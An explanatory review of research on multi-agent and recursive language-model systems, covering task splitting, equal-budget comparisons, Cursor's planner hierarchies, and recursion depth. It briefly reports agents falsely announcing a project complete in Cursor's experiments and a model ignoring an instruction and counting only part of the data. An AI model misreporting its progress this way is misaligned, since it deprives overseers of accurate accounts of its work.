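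In the earlier example of choosing a town, suppose the Leeds and York research each affect only the final recommendation. Each is then connected to the recommendation by a bridge, so a subagent can do each one. But if the York research depends on whether the Leeds research counted flats as houses, a line also connects the two towns. Cutting either town's line to the recommendation then no longer separates the graph, so under the rule the same agent handles both towns.

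The researchers prove that cutting at a bridge never increases the context that agents have to reread, provided the whole graph is known. For example, a single agent that takes ten steps of 1,000 tokens each rereads 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 9) = 45,000 tokens. If a bridge joins the fifth step to the sixth, two agents can take five steps each and reread 10,000 tokens apiece. The second agent also rereads the 1,000-token result of step five at each of its five steps, which adds 5,000 tokens and brings the total to 25,000. The proof doesn't count the tokens used for instructions or consider that a single agent could summarise its context.

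In a real run, nobody knows the graph beforehand, so the researchers' system, SAIGE, predicts which later steps will need the current result. It starts a subagent if there is exactly one such step and the line to it appears to be a bridge. The parent agent waits, and if the subagent fails, the parent records the failure and retries up to a fixed limit. Subagents look up one another's results only when they need them.

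Yuan and colleagues compared SAIGE with a single agent and three existing team designs, TDAG, DynTaskMAS and Graph-of-Agents (GoA). TDAG creates a subagent for each subtask and revises the subtasks as results arrive, DynTaskMAS schedules parallel work from a changing graph of tasks, and GoA has agents refine one another's answers. All five ran on OpenAI's Codex harness. These are the scores with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

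| Benchmark | Single agent | TDAG | DynTaskMAS | GoA | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 76.7 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 67.5 | 75.5 |
| NL2Repo (writing whole programs) | 48.7 | 47.4 | 44.2 | 41.0 | 49.2 |
| Deep Research Bench II | 51.5 | 54.4 | 53.4 | 48.4 | 55.2 |
| AgentIF-OneDay (everyday tasks) | 53.6 | 59.9 | 65.9 | 52.7 | 71.8 |

The three older designs did worse than a single agent on both programming benchmarks, while SAIGE roughly matched it. SAIGE did best on research and everyday tasks, where the researchers found more bridges. Because they examined the structure of the tasks after running them, these results support their explanation but don't test it as a prediction. SAIGE's predictions of where the bridges lay were only moderately accurate on the everyday tasks. Their F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false bridges, was 0.66 out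 of 1.

The study adds up the input and output tokens of every agent in a team but doesn't equalise the totals between teams and single agents. On Deep Research Bench II, SAIGE used slightly fewer input tokens than the single agent (2,745 million against 2,805 million) but more output tokens (20 million against 7 million). Providers usually charge more for output tokens, so SAIGE could still have cost more.

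Every team in the main comparison had at most four agents, including the first, and a maximum depth of 1, so the results don't show how deeper trees perform. A smaller test at depths 2 and 3 mostly gave lower scores, but it used no more than six agents. Adding agents at depth 1 didn't help either. On the everyday tasks, SAIGE's score fell from 71.8 with up to four agents to 64.0 with up to six, while its input tokens nearly doubled. These tasks had 2.82 bridges on average, which would divide each task into about four parts.

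Splitting a task wrongly can also stop a run from making progress. In one task, a team had to build the game Doom for a particular processor and run it in a simulator. The split didn't account for the build's dependence on the simulator's memory layout. One agent kept changing settings that weren't the problem while another kept rebuilding and testing the program.

### Single agents with the same budget

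Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before answering. The questions required several linked facts, and the agents had no tools. At a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% across four models. Teams that split the question into parallel subtasks averaged 36.9%, and debating teams, the best kind at that limit, averaged 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 42.6% and the best teams 42.3%. Teams had a clear lead only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. Models could use fewer tokens than the limit allowed, and at the 1,000-token limit Gemini 2.5 Flash used about twice as much visible thinking in a team as alone.

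The researchers' argument uses the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. An agent writes its message from its context, so the message can't contain more information about the answer than the context does. A single agent with the whole context could, in principle, write the same message and then use it. This argument assumes that one agent can hold all the material and use it well. When the researchers replaced 70% of the text with random words, a team that worked through the question in steps did better than the single agent. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent still did better.

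The argument applies best when every agent starts with the same information, because separate agents may then add little. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) describes tests in which one agent played all the roles of a team in turn within a single conversation. The single agent matched or slightly beat the team at much lower cost, largely because the computer could reuse its work on text it had already processed. The argument doesn't settle the case of a research team whose subagents read far more pages than one context can hold.

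Counting model calls gives a similar result. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic, using the same number of calls to improve the prompts of each. On 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain. With the improved prompts, the team needed 1.8 times as many calls per task. The critic never changed the executor's decision. The study tested only one small model, with 7 billion parameters, and stronger models might make better use of the roles.

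*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine studies. Many had compared teams with a single attempt by one model, which gives the team more chances to get the answer right. A fairer baseline takes several answers from the same model and uses the most common one. In 53 of the 123 cases where a team beat a single attempt, its advantage disappeared against this baseline. Against baselines with several samples or a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. But six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, and many tested debates, so a developer can't use the average to predict how often a boss agent with subagents will help.

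Sajjadi Mohammadabadi identifies three cases where communication can help: agents have different evidence, an outside check can verify their work, or different models make different mistakes. Having different evidence isn't enough by itself. In one test, five copies of a small model each received only some of the clues needed to choose among four candidates. After debating, they chose correctly 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and used 23,604 tokens per question. A single copy with all the clues was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens. The debating agents shared all their private clues in only 6% of the debates.

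### Stronger models

Stronger models seem to shrink the advantage of teams without always removing it. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna did better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a single agent on all four benchmarks. With Luna instead of DeepSeek, SAIGE's lead fell from 18.2 points to 12.1 on everyday tasks and from 3.7 to 2.9 on research. On writing whole programs, SAIGE went from half a point ahead to 0.8 behind. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the change was in the same direction on all four benchmarks.

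When Kim and colleagues tested newer models, the best team raised GPT-5.2's web research score from 45% to 48%, a difference small enough to be chance on 100 tasks. The best teams raised Gemini 3.0 Pro's score from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash's from 34% to 48%. All three models had the same general ability score, so how much a team helps seems to depend more on how well the model does the task alone than on its general ability. Tran and Kiela also tried successive Gemini models with no limit on thinking. Both the single agent and the team did better with better models, and the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead.

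It also matters which agent gets the stronger model. Kim and colleagues paired a strong and a weak model from each of three companies on web research, and all three pairs did better when the subagents had the strong model. With Claude models, for example, a weak boss agent with strong subagents scored 42%, while a strong boss agent with weak subagents scored 37%. Anthropic's research system, by contrast, had used its larger model for the boss agent. The differences were only two to five points, so it is worth testing both arrangements before giving the cheaper model to the subagents.

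## Cursor's coding experiments: planners that create planners

Kim and colleagues gave each boss agent three subagents, while Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has run hundreds of agents at once on a single program for days or weeks at a time. Cursor's boss agents can also start further boss agents. Wilson Lin's January 2026 post on the company's blog, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes the early experiments. In the main one, agents tried to build a web browser from scratch.

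Lin, a Cursor engineer, had begun with a single agent. It wrote a plan for a browser, and Lin repeatedly told it to "keep going". The agent lost track of what it was doing and often announced success when the browser was nowhere near finished. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, a longer account from the next month, Lin concluded that the job was too big for one agent and had to be split.

### Twenty agents and one lock

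In Cursor's first team, the agents had equal rank and coordinated through a shared file. Each agent checked the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, the harness used a lock, which only one agent could hold at a time.

Agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it. Some crashed while holding it, and others changed the file without taking the lock. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Suppose each agent works on a task for ten minutes and then holds the lock for five. A single agent finishes a task every fifteen minutes. Since only one agent can hold the lock at a time, a team of any size can finish only one task every five minutes, so twenty agents do the work of three.

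Cursor then tried optimistic concurrency control, a method from database design. Any agent could read the file at any time, but an attempt to change it failed if another agent had changed it since the first one read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and work continued for long periods without progress. According to Lin, this happened because no agent was responsible for the whole project and because a big change was more likely to conflict with another agent's work. Cursor published no measurements of this, but the explanation is plausible because an agent that may choose any task on a list has little reason to choose the hardest one.

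### Planners, workers and a judge

Cursor's answer was a hierarchy. As Lin described it in January, it works in cycles:

1. A planner explores the code and creates tasks.
2. If part of the project needs its own planning, the planner starts a sub-planner for that part. The sub-planner works in the same way.
3. A worker takes one task, finishes it without consulting other workers, and adds its changes to the shared code.
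4. At the end of the cycle, a judge agent decides whether to run another. If it does, the next cycle makes a fresh start.

The recursion is in step 2. Workers don't start other agents, so a branch stops growing once its planners create only tasks. The judge ends the run, but it is also a language model and could keep ordering new cycles. It acts only at the end of a cycle, so it can't interrupt planners that keep dividing the work. Lin gives no limit on the number of planners, their depth or the number of cycles, so this design isn't guaranteed to stop.

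The machines did limit how many agents could run at once. Lin told Simon Willison that each machine ran about 300 at a time (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*).

### Removing the judge

In Lin's February account, the sub-planners and the judge belong to different versions of the system. In the version with the judge, one planner wrote the whole plan, an executor started workers to carry it out, and the judge checked the result. The slowest worker held up every cycle, and the plan couldn't change when workers discovered problems.

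Cursor therefore merged the planner and executor into one agent that ran continuously. It also removed the judge, because agents seemed reasonably good at following instructions to completion. The merged agent began to sleep at random, do the workers' jobs itself, start only a few narrow tasks, and falsely announce that the project was complete. Lin blamed the number of roles the agent had, but a judge might have caught the false announcements.

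The next version divided the roles again and added the sub-planners. A root planner owns the whole project and writes no code, and each sub-planner owns one part of the project. Each worker has its own copy of the code. When it finishes, it reports its changes, along with any concerns and discoveries, to the planner that requested the task. Planners therefore get this kind of information as each worker finishes, whereas Anthropic's lead agent received it only at the end of a round.

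Cursor also dropped the integrator, an agent that checked and merged the workers' changes. Hundreds of workers had to wait for it, and they could resolve most conflicts themselves.

Cursor did not bring back the judge, and Lin describes nothing else that ends a run. A planner that considers itself done still receives reports and can respond with more tasks. As with BabyAGI, the tasks run out only if planners add fewer than one per report on average. This is unlikely when the project is a browser, since there is always another feature to build. Lin told Willison that nobody could steer a run once it had started, and that "the only thing you can do is stop it".

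The prompt's wording also affected the number of tasks. When Cursor told planners to "generate many tasks", they produced only a few, but asking for 20 to 100 made them much more ambitious. One phrase can therefore increase the fan-out severalfold, and the effect multiplies when sub-planners receive the same phrase.

In practice, the planners didn't multiply out of control. A screenshot in Willison's interview shows one machine after almost 46 hours of work on CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. It had nine planners, none of them done, with 232 finished tasks and 111 in progress, or about 38 tasks per planner. The agents had read 12.9 billion tokens and written 514 million, a ratio of about 25 to 1, no doubt mostly because each pass resends the context.

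### What the agents built

Cursor used its agents on several large projects. The figures for the graphics-chip programs come from *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system*, by Lin, Modi and colleagues, which describes a joint project with the chipmaker NVIDIA.

| Project | Run length | Agents | Output | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | About a week | About 2,000 at once at the peak | Over 1 million lines of code | Trillions |
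| Moving Cursor's own code from one web framework to another | Over three weeks | Not reported | 266,000 lines added, 193,000 removed | Not reported |
| Faster programs for graphics chips | Three weeks | One planner, unknown number of workers | 235 programs | Not reported |

The framework change passed Cursor's automatic tests but still needed careful human review when Lin described it. Success was easier to measure for the graphics-chip programs, which ran 38% faster on average than code that a single agent had optimised, and beat it on 149 of the 235 problems. This doesn't show that a team is better than one agent with the same resources, because Lin and colleagues don't report how much computing the single agent used. The benchmark could rank two versions of a program, but it gave no obvious stopping point, since most programs remained far from the hardware's limit.

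The browser, called FastRender, attracted the most attention. Cursor's chief executive wrote that it "kind of works", and a Cursor engineer told Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today". Two days after the announcement, a pseudonymous programmer, embedding-shapes (2026), tried to build the browser and got 34 errors. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, the programmer also reported that none of the last 100 commits (saved sets of changes) compiled cleanly into a working program.

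This was partly deliberate. When Cursor required every commit to be correct, one typo could stop the whole team because agents would all try to fix it. Cursor instead accepted a small, steady rate of errors and planned to clean up at the end. A hundred commits also took the agents little more than half an hour at their average pace, since they made nearly 30,000, mostly in one week. But Cursor had published the broken version, evidently before finishing the clean-up. Within days, Lin replied on a forum as wilsonzlin that the errors "have now been resolved". Willison (2026), in a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, then built the browser and loaded Google's home page and his own site. Both were legible, with obvious glitches.

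The agents also reused more existing code than "from scratch" suggests. They brought in Taffy, a library that lays out parts of a page, and QuickJS, an engine for the programming language JavaScript. Lin believed an agent added QuickJS to use until other agents finished the browser's own engine, which was based on an earlier personal project of Lin's. Lin attributed the reuse to instructions that didn't say which libraries to avoid, and agents in a later run weren't allowed to use some of them. The reuse also makes it harder to count the lines the agents wrote. *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the code repository contained 3.16 million lines of Rust, the project's language, including outside libraries and test files. Cursor's chief operating officer put the agents' output at 1.3 million lines.

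Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain the browser engine Servo, agreed with Lin that the agents had done more than connect existing libraries. But he called the result "a uniquely bad design" that could never support a real browser. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, which puts it among the worst 5% of systems the company sees. The company sells this kind of analysis, so it has an interest in finding problems, but the low score is consistent with Terzian's criticism.

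The programmer behind the failed build then made a basic browser by directing a single agent for three days. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reported that the browser had 20,000 lines of code and used no outside Rust libraries. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two projects had different goals and a person guided this one throughout, but it does show that much of FastRender's size was unnecessary for displaying simple pages.

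### A run that people had to pause

*Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) compared the old system with a new one on a task that is easier to grade. The agents had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, with no internet access and no copy of the original. Cursor then graded the result on millions of database queries with known answers, without telling the agents about this test.

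The old system went out of control when the model Grok 4.5 was both planner and worker. It made 68,000 commits in about two hours, roughly 70 times the new system's pace, and ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts, in which two agents' changes to the same file clash. One file, which 1,173 agents had edited, was involved in 7,771 of these conflicts. Planners unaware of one another had built three packages for SQL, the language of database queries. Conflicts were still becoming more frequent when Cursor's staff paused the run.

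The new system had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours. Cursor had changed many things at once, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered:

- Planners make the design decisions themselves and must ensure that no two branches decide the same question.
- Agents record decisions in shared documents, and the code refers back to them.
- A neutral agent resolves merge conflicts.
- Workers can flag a file that has grown too large. The system then blocks changes to it until another agent has split it up.
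- Several reviewers check the work, each seeing different material.

Some of these jobs resemble those of the integrator and judge that Cursor had removed, but work doesn't have to queue for one central agent. The neutral agent, for example, steps in only when changes clash.

After four hours, the new system passed between 73% and 85% of the test, depending on the models, and the old one between 11% and 77%. All four versions of the new system later reached 100%. The old system also reached 100% when the planner was Claude Fable 5 and the workers used Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, but it needed 64,305 lines of code where the new one needed 9,908. Whether the old system finished the job or spiraled therefore depended on the models.

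None of the changes Lin describes caps the number of agents. Cursor had also wanted to test OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw "runaway spirals unlike anything the other models produced". Lin thought the model was unusually sensitive to literal and emphasised wording. Cursor had no time to rewrite the prompts, so it used the older GPT-5.5 instead.

The cheapest run, with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Composer 2.5 as worker, cost $1,339, while the run with GPT-5.5 in both roles cost $10,565. This seems to favour giving the stronger model to the planner, whereas Kim and colleagues found that strong subagents helped more. But The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* puts Composer 2.5 level with GPT-5.5 on benchmarks, so the worker in the cheapest run wasn't a weak model. Lower prices explain only part of the saving, because the cheapest run also used fewer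 tokens, 2.6 billion compared with 14.7 billion for the GPT-5.5 run.

### OpenAI's 10,000 agents

In September 2026, OpenAI used a still larger team to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Roughly 10,000 agents took part, at a cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Quanta Magazine describes them as autonomous agents working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. They found the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started, having sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens, according to OpenAI figures that Willison quotes. That is around 48,000 tokens per message, so the agents did a lot of work between messages, but we can't tell from the totals whether they had planners or could start other agents. GPT-6 Astra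 then spent 17 hours putting the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Such a check gives a clear reason to stop, provided that the statement in Lean matches the original problem. There is no equivalent check for a browser, or for most of the tasks that people give to agents. OpenAI's agents also wrote another 170 billion tokens on other problems, and even in mathematics the check can end a search only if the agents find a proof.

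## Recursive language models and whether deeper recursion helps

Cursor's planners could start further planners, but its experiments didn't isolate the effect of the extra depth. Researchers working on very long documents have studied it more directly. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, gave models documents of up to 11 million tokens without putting the text in their contexts. The harness instead keeps the text in the memory of a running Python program. The model writes code to inspect it, and the code can call a language model on any piece. The researchers call this arrangement a recursive language model, or RLM. It works as follows:

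1. The harness loads the document into the program's memory. It gives the model the question and some basic facts about the document, such as its length.
2. The model writes code. The code might print the first few lines, search for a word, or send a passage to a language model with a question about it.
3. The program runs the code and keeps the results in memory. The model sees only a shortened version of whatever the code prints.
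4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model marks an answer as final. The answer can be something the program has assembled, so it can be longer than any text the model could write itself.

### Counting complaints in 200,000 messages

Suppose a shop has 200,000 customer messages of 50 tokens each and wants to know how many complain about late deliveries. The messages total 10 million tokens, but GPT-5's context window holds 272,000.

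The model prints ten messages and finds that each has its own line. It then writes a loop that sends 500 messages at a time to a language model, which labels each one yes or no. A search for the word "late" would miss "still waiting for my parcel" and count every message about chocolate. The loop makes 400 calls of about 25,000 tokens each, and the program stores the labels and counts the yeses. Together, the calls process all 10 million tokens, while the model that wrote the loop processes only a few thousand.

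Anthropic's lead agent has to write every message to a subagent itself, whereas an RLM can make 400 calls with a few lines of code, or 200,000 if it sends one message per call. Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, tended to do the latter. Zhang and colleagues had to add a warning to its prompt because it otherwise made thousands of calls for basic tasks.

In one run, Qwen3-Coder had to determine whether more of 3,182 trivia questions asked for a description or a number. It went through the list in batches of 30 and made 382 calls in the main step. It was instructed not to estimate, but its code for the final count covered only the first 1,000 questions. The answer was correct, and the run cost $0.38.

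### Scores and costs

Zhang and colleagues tested RLMs with different depth limits. At depth 0, the model has the program, but its code can't call a model. At depth 1, the default, the code can call a model that reads its piece and answers without a program or tools of its own. At depth 2 or more, a call can start another complete RLM. At the deepest level, a request for another RLM becomes an ordinary model call, so the nesting stops.

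The table gives scores out of 100, followed by the average cost per question where the researchers report one. GPT-5 is the main model, and the smaller GPT-5-mini handles the calls. CodeQA asks about large bodies of code. The BrowseComp-Plus questions come with 1,000 documents, or 6 to 11 million tokens. OOLONG requires a judgement about nearly every line of a long list, and OOLONG-Pairs asks for every pair of users who meet some condition.

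| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Agent that summarises its context when full | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the document in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM, depth 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
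| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| RLM, depth 2 | 66.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

On the first two benchmarks, most of the gain comes from keeping the document outside the context. OpenCode did this with an ordinary file and scored about as well as the RLMs. The calls matter more on OOLONG, where one layer of them raised the score from 36 to 56. OOLONG-Pairs documents have only 32,000 tokens and fit easily in GPT-5's window, yet GPT-5 alone scored almost nothing. An RLM can label each user once and have the program write out the pairs, of which there were 8,515 in one run where 131 users met the condition.

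Average costs don't show how widely individual runs varied. The median RLM run cost less than the median run of the model alone, but in some runs the model had difficulty and the cost was much higher. On OOLONG at depth 2, the standard deviation was $3.25, about three times the average cost.

Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, repeated the comparison between depth 0 and depth 1 on three of the benchmarks. With GPT-5, the version without calls scored higher on CodeQA (65.2 against 59.5) and BrowseComp-Plus (89.7 against 86.0) but lower on OOLONG (50.5 against 53.0). With Qwen3-Coder, the calls helped on all three. In Zhang and colleagues' earlier tests, by contrast, the calls helped GPT-5 on every benchmark but lowered Qwen3-Coder's scores on CodeQA and, slightly, on BrowseComp-Plus. CodeQA and OOLONG have only 50 questions each in these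 tests, so one question is worth about two points and chance could explain much of the disagreement.

Alizadeh and colleagues gained more by running the model eight times on each question. They kept the runs that gave the most common answer and chose among them, favouring short runs in which the model had reported high confidence. With GPT-5 and no calls, this method scored 74.1 on CodeQA and beat the ordinary depth-1 RLM on all three benchmarks. Eight runs use more tokens than one, so the result shows only that there may be better ways to use the extra computation, and calls may still be useful.

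How the model splits the task also matters. On LongCoT-mini, a test of long chains of reasoning, GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7% of the problems and a depth-1 RLM solved 50.6%. But on the mathematics problems, using the RLM lowered the score from 26.0% to 5.6%. When Zhang and colleagues added detailed instructions for splitting a problem and checking each part, the RLM's mathematics score rose to 32.0% and its overall score to 65.6%.

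### When an RLM stops

The loop ends only when the model marks an answer as final, and models can get this wrong. In one OOLONG-Pairs run, which cost $1.12, Qwen3-Coder had the right list of pairs after its first step and tried to submit it, but the submission failed. It then checked the list, rebuilt it several times with new calls, and finally submitted a wrong answer.

Every pass adds text to the main model's context, which limits the number of passes. If each pass adds at least 2,000 tokens, GPT-5's window fills after at most 136 passes. But a single pass can make any number of calls, and its code can loop forever, so the harness also needs a time limit. Alizadeh and colleagues capped runs at 30 steps and each step at 600 seconds, so a run could last at most about five hours.

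### Recursive Agent Harnesses

Lumer and Paul (2026), in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, replaced an RLM's plain model calls with full agents. Each one can read and write files, run code, search the web and start further agents. An agent can spawn subagents in two ways:

- For one to five pieces of work, it requests each subagent with an ordinary tool call. The model's provider limits the number of tool calls in one pass.
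- For more, it writes a script that starts all the subagents in parallel and waits for them. The provider's limit doesn't apply to the script, which can start thousands.

Each subagent writes its result to a shared file, and the parent's script combines the results at the end. The parent sees the script's final output but none of the subagents' reasoning. The subagents can't communicate with one another, which keeps one subagent's mistakes out of the others' contexts but also prevents it from telling the others about a discovery, a problem that Cognition had left open. On OOLONG this hardly matters, because an agent can usually label one entry without knowing the others.

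The default depth limit is 3, but each agent can start any number of subagents. If every agent above the bottom layer started 1,000 subagents, the run would have just over a billion agents. The spawn tree would be finite but too expensive to run. A cap on the total must also count the agents that scripts start, which a cap on tool calls alone would miss. Another system, Lossless Context Management, has no fixed depth limit and instead requires each delegation to shrink the task.

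Lumer and Paul tested their system on 199 OOLONG questions about documents of 1,000 to 4 million tokens. It scored 81.4% with GPT-5 and 89.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An earlier study had reported lower scores with GPT-5: 59.2% for the model with the whole document in its context, 64.4% for an RLM and 71.8% for Codex.

Lumer and Paul attribute the gain over Codex to the harness, because the model was the same. But they didn't measure token use, so some of the gain may have come from extra computation. The GPT-5 version also did best on documents that would fit in its context window. It scored between 73% and 100% at each length up to 131,000 tokens, and between 53% and 80% at longer ones. Each length had about 15 questions.

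The study doesn't compare different depth limits. Labelling thousands of separate entries needs only one layer of subagents, so the result supports giving subagents tools but gives little evidence on whether they should start subagents of their own.

### Wang's test of a second layer

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) compared RLMs at depths 1 and 2 using two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. The tests were S-NIAH, which requires finding a single item hidden in a long text, and OOLONG.

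| Test | Model | Model alone | RLM, depth 1 | RLM, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH | DeepSeek v3.2 | 100% | 85% | 70% |
| S-NIAH | Kimi K2 | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| OOLONG | DeepSeek v3.2 | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| OOLONG | Kimi K2 | 86.6% | 60.0% | 55.0% |

The second layer never improved a score, and it took much longer. On S-NIAH, DeepSeek on its own took 3.6 seconds per question, compared with 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Kimi K2 averaged 545.5 seconds at depth 2. Wang built on Zhang and colleagues' implementation, which makes calls one at a time, so parallel calls might have reduced the delay.

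Some of the failures show how a second layer can go wrong. Asked for the "special magic numbers" in a text, DeepSeek answered with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which physicists call magic numbers because atomic nuclei with those numbers of protons or neutrons are unusually stable. That is the answer one would expect from a model that received the question without the text. In another run, DeepSeek took 741.5 seconds to write only 11,715 tokens, and Wang found it repeatedly making new calls to check answers it already had.

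*Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites Wang's result as evidence that gains beyond depth 1 "have proven elusive", then reports gains at greater depth after training a model to delegate. But Wang's evidence is thin. Each score comes from one run of 20 questions, so the OOLONG scores at depths 1 and 2 differ by the equivalent of one or two questions. The OOLONG documents had at most 65,000 tokens, so the models had little need for an RLM. DeepSeek's 0% is also misleading, because in an early run with that score, Wang found that the model had reached the answers but written them in the wrong format.

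Zhang and colleagues tested greater depths in a 2026 revision of their paper. GPT-5's average over the four benchmarks rose from 66.8 at depth 1 to 70.0 at depth 2 and 71.0 at depth 3. Nearly all of the gain came from OOLONG-Pairs, which has only 20 questions.

Qwen3-Coder's results were mixed:

| Benchmark | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
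| BrowseComp-Plus | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| OOLONG | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

The researchers attribute the losses to syntax errors. Qwen3-Coder often wrote code that failed, and at greater depths the RLMs it called wrote faulty code too. That explanation fits the drop on OOLONG but not the large gain on BrowseComp-Plus. The tests suggest that a second layer can help a model that writes reliable code, but it is hard to predict which tasks will benefit.

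### What unlimited depth could do in theory

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies recursion depth mathematically. Its model has two special actions. A call pauses the current context and opens a new one for a subtask. A return closes the new context and passes only its answer back to the paused one. The model reads one context at a time, so any number of others can wait in storage.

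Let S be the length of the longest single context. The researchers prove the following, ignoring constant factors and with "steps" meaning those of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer:

| Arrangement | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|
| One context that only grows | All that take S steps, and none that need more than roughly S² |
| One context that the model can summarise and clear | Those whose working memory fits in S symbols |
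| A fixed number of layers | The same as with summaries |
| Unlimited layers | Those that take up to 2^(cS) steps, for any constant c |

A context that the model can clear is like a whiteboard of fixed size. The model can keep rewriting it for a very long time but can never store more than it holds at once. A fixed number of recursion layers adds a few more whiteboards, which increases total storage only by a constant factor. With unlimited layers, the contexts waiting for their subcalls to return can together hold exponentially more than any single context.

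A recursive model can carry out a long calculation using only short contexts. Suppose a simple computer, whose memory is a row of cells, runs for a million steps, and the model must work out what one cell holds at the end. That depends only on what the cell and its two neighbours held one step earlier, so the model can make three calls about the previous step, each of which makes three calls about the step before that, and so on back to the input. Each context needs only the input, a step number and a cell number. A step number up to a million takes 20 binary digits, so every context stays short, but the chain of waiting contexts can be a million layers deep. Unless the system saves and reuses answers, the number of calls also triples with each step back, reaching about 3.5 billion at the 20th.

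The theorem for unlimited layers has several assumptions:

- The context is at least as long as the input.
- The model is an idealised Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It has a fixed size and parameters that make it carry out every step correctly.
- Depth and running time have no limit, and both may grow exponentially.

Recursion has a proven exponential advantage over a single context that only grows. Its advantage over a context with summaries depends on the conjecture that some problems solvable in exponential time need more than a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe this conjecture, but nobody has proved it.

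The first assumption excludes the main use of RLMs, which is reading inputs longer than the context window. Yang and colleagues list RLMs among the shallow methods that are no more powerful than summaries. But their limit counts everything the harness stores for a context, and an RLM's program can store far more than the context window holds. Under their definition, an RLM is limited by the size of its program's memory.

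The theorem also can't settle Wang's dispute with Zhang and colleagues. Three layers are still a fixed number, so the theorem doesn't predict a gain from increasing one layer to three, but it doesn't rule one out, because it ignores constant factors and assumes that the model reads a crowded context as well as a short one. The proof shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them or that a current model will split a task sensibly and stop at the right time.

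Yang and colleagues also trained small models to follow recursive procedures. In one experiment, three models with the same 3-million-parameter design learned to work out who wins on a 4 × 4 Go board by training on an exact solver's searches. One model saw the searches written out in a single growing context, one saw them in a single context with summaries, and one saw them written with calls and returns. On longer searches than those in training, the growing-context model reproduced the solver's work correctly 1.0% of the time, the summarizing model 5.6% and the recursive model 38.5%. On ordinary test positions, the recursive model never needed more than 54 tokens of context, while the growing context reached 16,356. This supports the idea that recursion can help when the model knows how to divide the work. However, the solver supplied the division in this experiment, and an agent given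 an ordinary request has to find its own.

### Information lost between layers

Errors can build up as a hierarchy gets deeper. Suppose each layer preserves the information the root needs with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Three layers then preserve it with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. If the brief on the way down and the report on the way up each have a 0.9 chance of preserving it at every layer, the probability falls to 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

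That is for a single chain. If each agent starts three subagents, a tree of depth 3 has 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 subagents. If the final answer depends on all 39 reports being right, and each is right with probability 0.9, the chance of success is 0.9³⁹, or 1.6%. For a 73% chance of success, each report would have to be right 99.2% of the time.

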